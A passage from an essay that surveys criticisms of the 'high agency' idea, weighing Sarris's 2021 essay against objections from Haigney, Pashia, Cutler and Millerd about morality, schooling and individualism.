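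Some of this applies to Sarris. His definition leaves open what people should do with their agency, and a dictator would easily meet it. One of his examples is Leonardo's offer to serve the Duke of Milan, which was largely an offer to build weapons. Still, Sarris ties agency to useful and meaningful work throughout the essay, so he isn't praising every kind of action. The complaint about gambling hardly applies to him, because a teenager who bakes the same pastry every day for a summer and writes down the results is much closer to the person with the 401(k) than to a gambler.

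Sarris is closer to the fashion for high agency in his views on school. Haigney writes that high-agency enthusiasts distrust systems and think education undermines agency, because it teaches people to stand in line when they should be learning to cut it. Sarris wouldn't put it that way, but he thinks years of schooling leave people waiting for instructions. Haigney has some sympathy with the enthusiasts. She recalls that when she was in college a decade ago, people explained things as "structural", perhaps too often. Sarris made a similar complaint in 2021.

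Other critics object that the idea is too individualistic. User Mag's *Are you high agency?* points out that an American can have any amount of agency and still lose a house to medical debt. Mason Pashia (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Agency*, calls agency without community and the right conditions "just a new word for bootstraps". The 2021 essay withstands this objection better than most writing on the subject because so much of it is about conditions. Carnegie needed a telegraph office that hired 13-year-olds, and Jobs needed Hewlett to answer the phone. The consultant John Cutler (2026), in *TBM 454*, goes further and would stop treating the person and the surroundings as separate, though he grants that the usual advice about taking charge of your circumstances can help people who feel powerless.

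Millerd's enthusiasm has also cooled. In *On Wise Agency, Part 1* (Pathless Path, 2025), which doesn't mention Sarris, he writes that agency has become a meme that can cover anything from ironically ordering 153 chicken nuggets at 2 am to cheering on an authoritarian leader. He now distinguishes wise agency from foolish agency, and says that seeing so much of the foolish kind has made him hesitant to write about agency.
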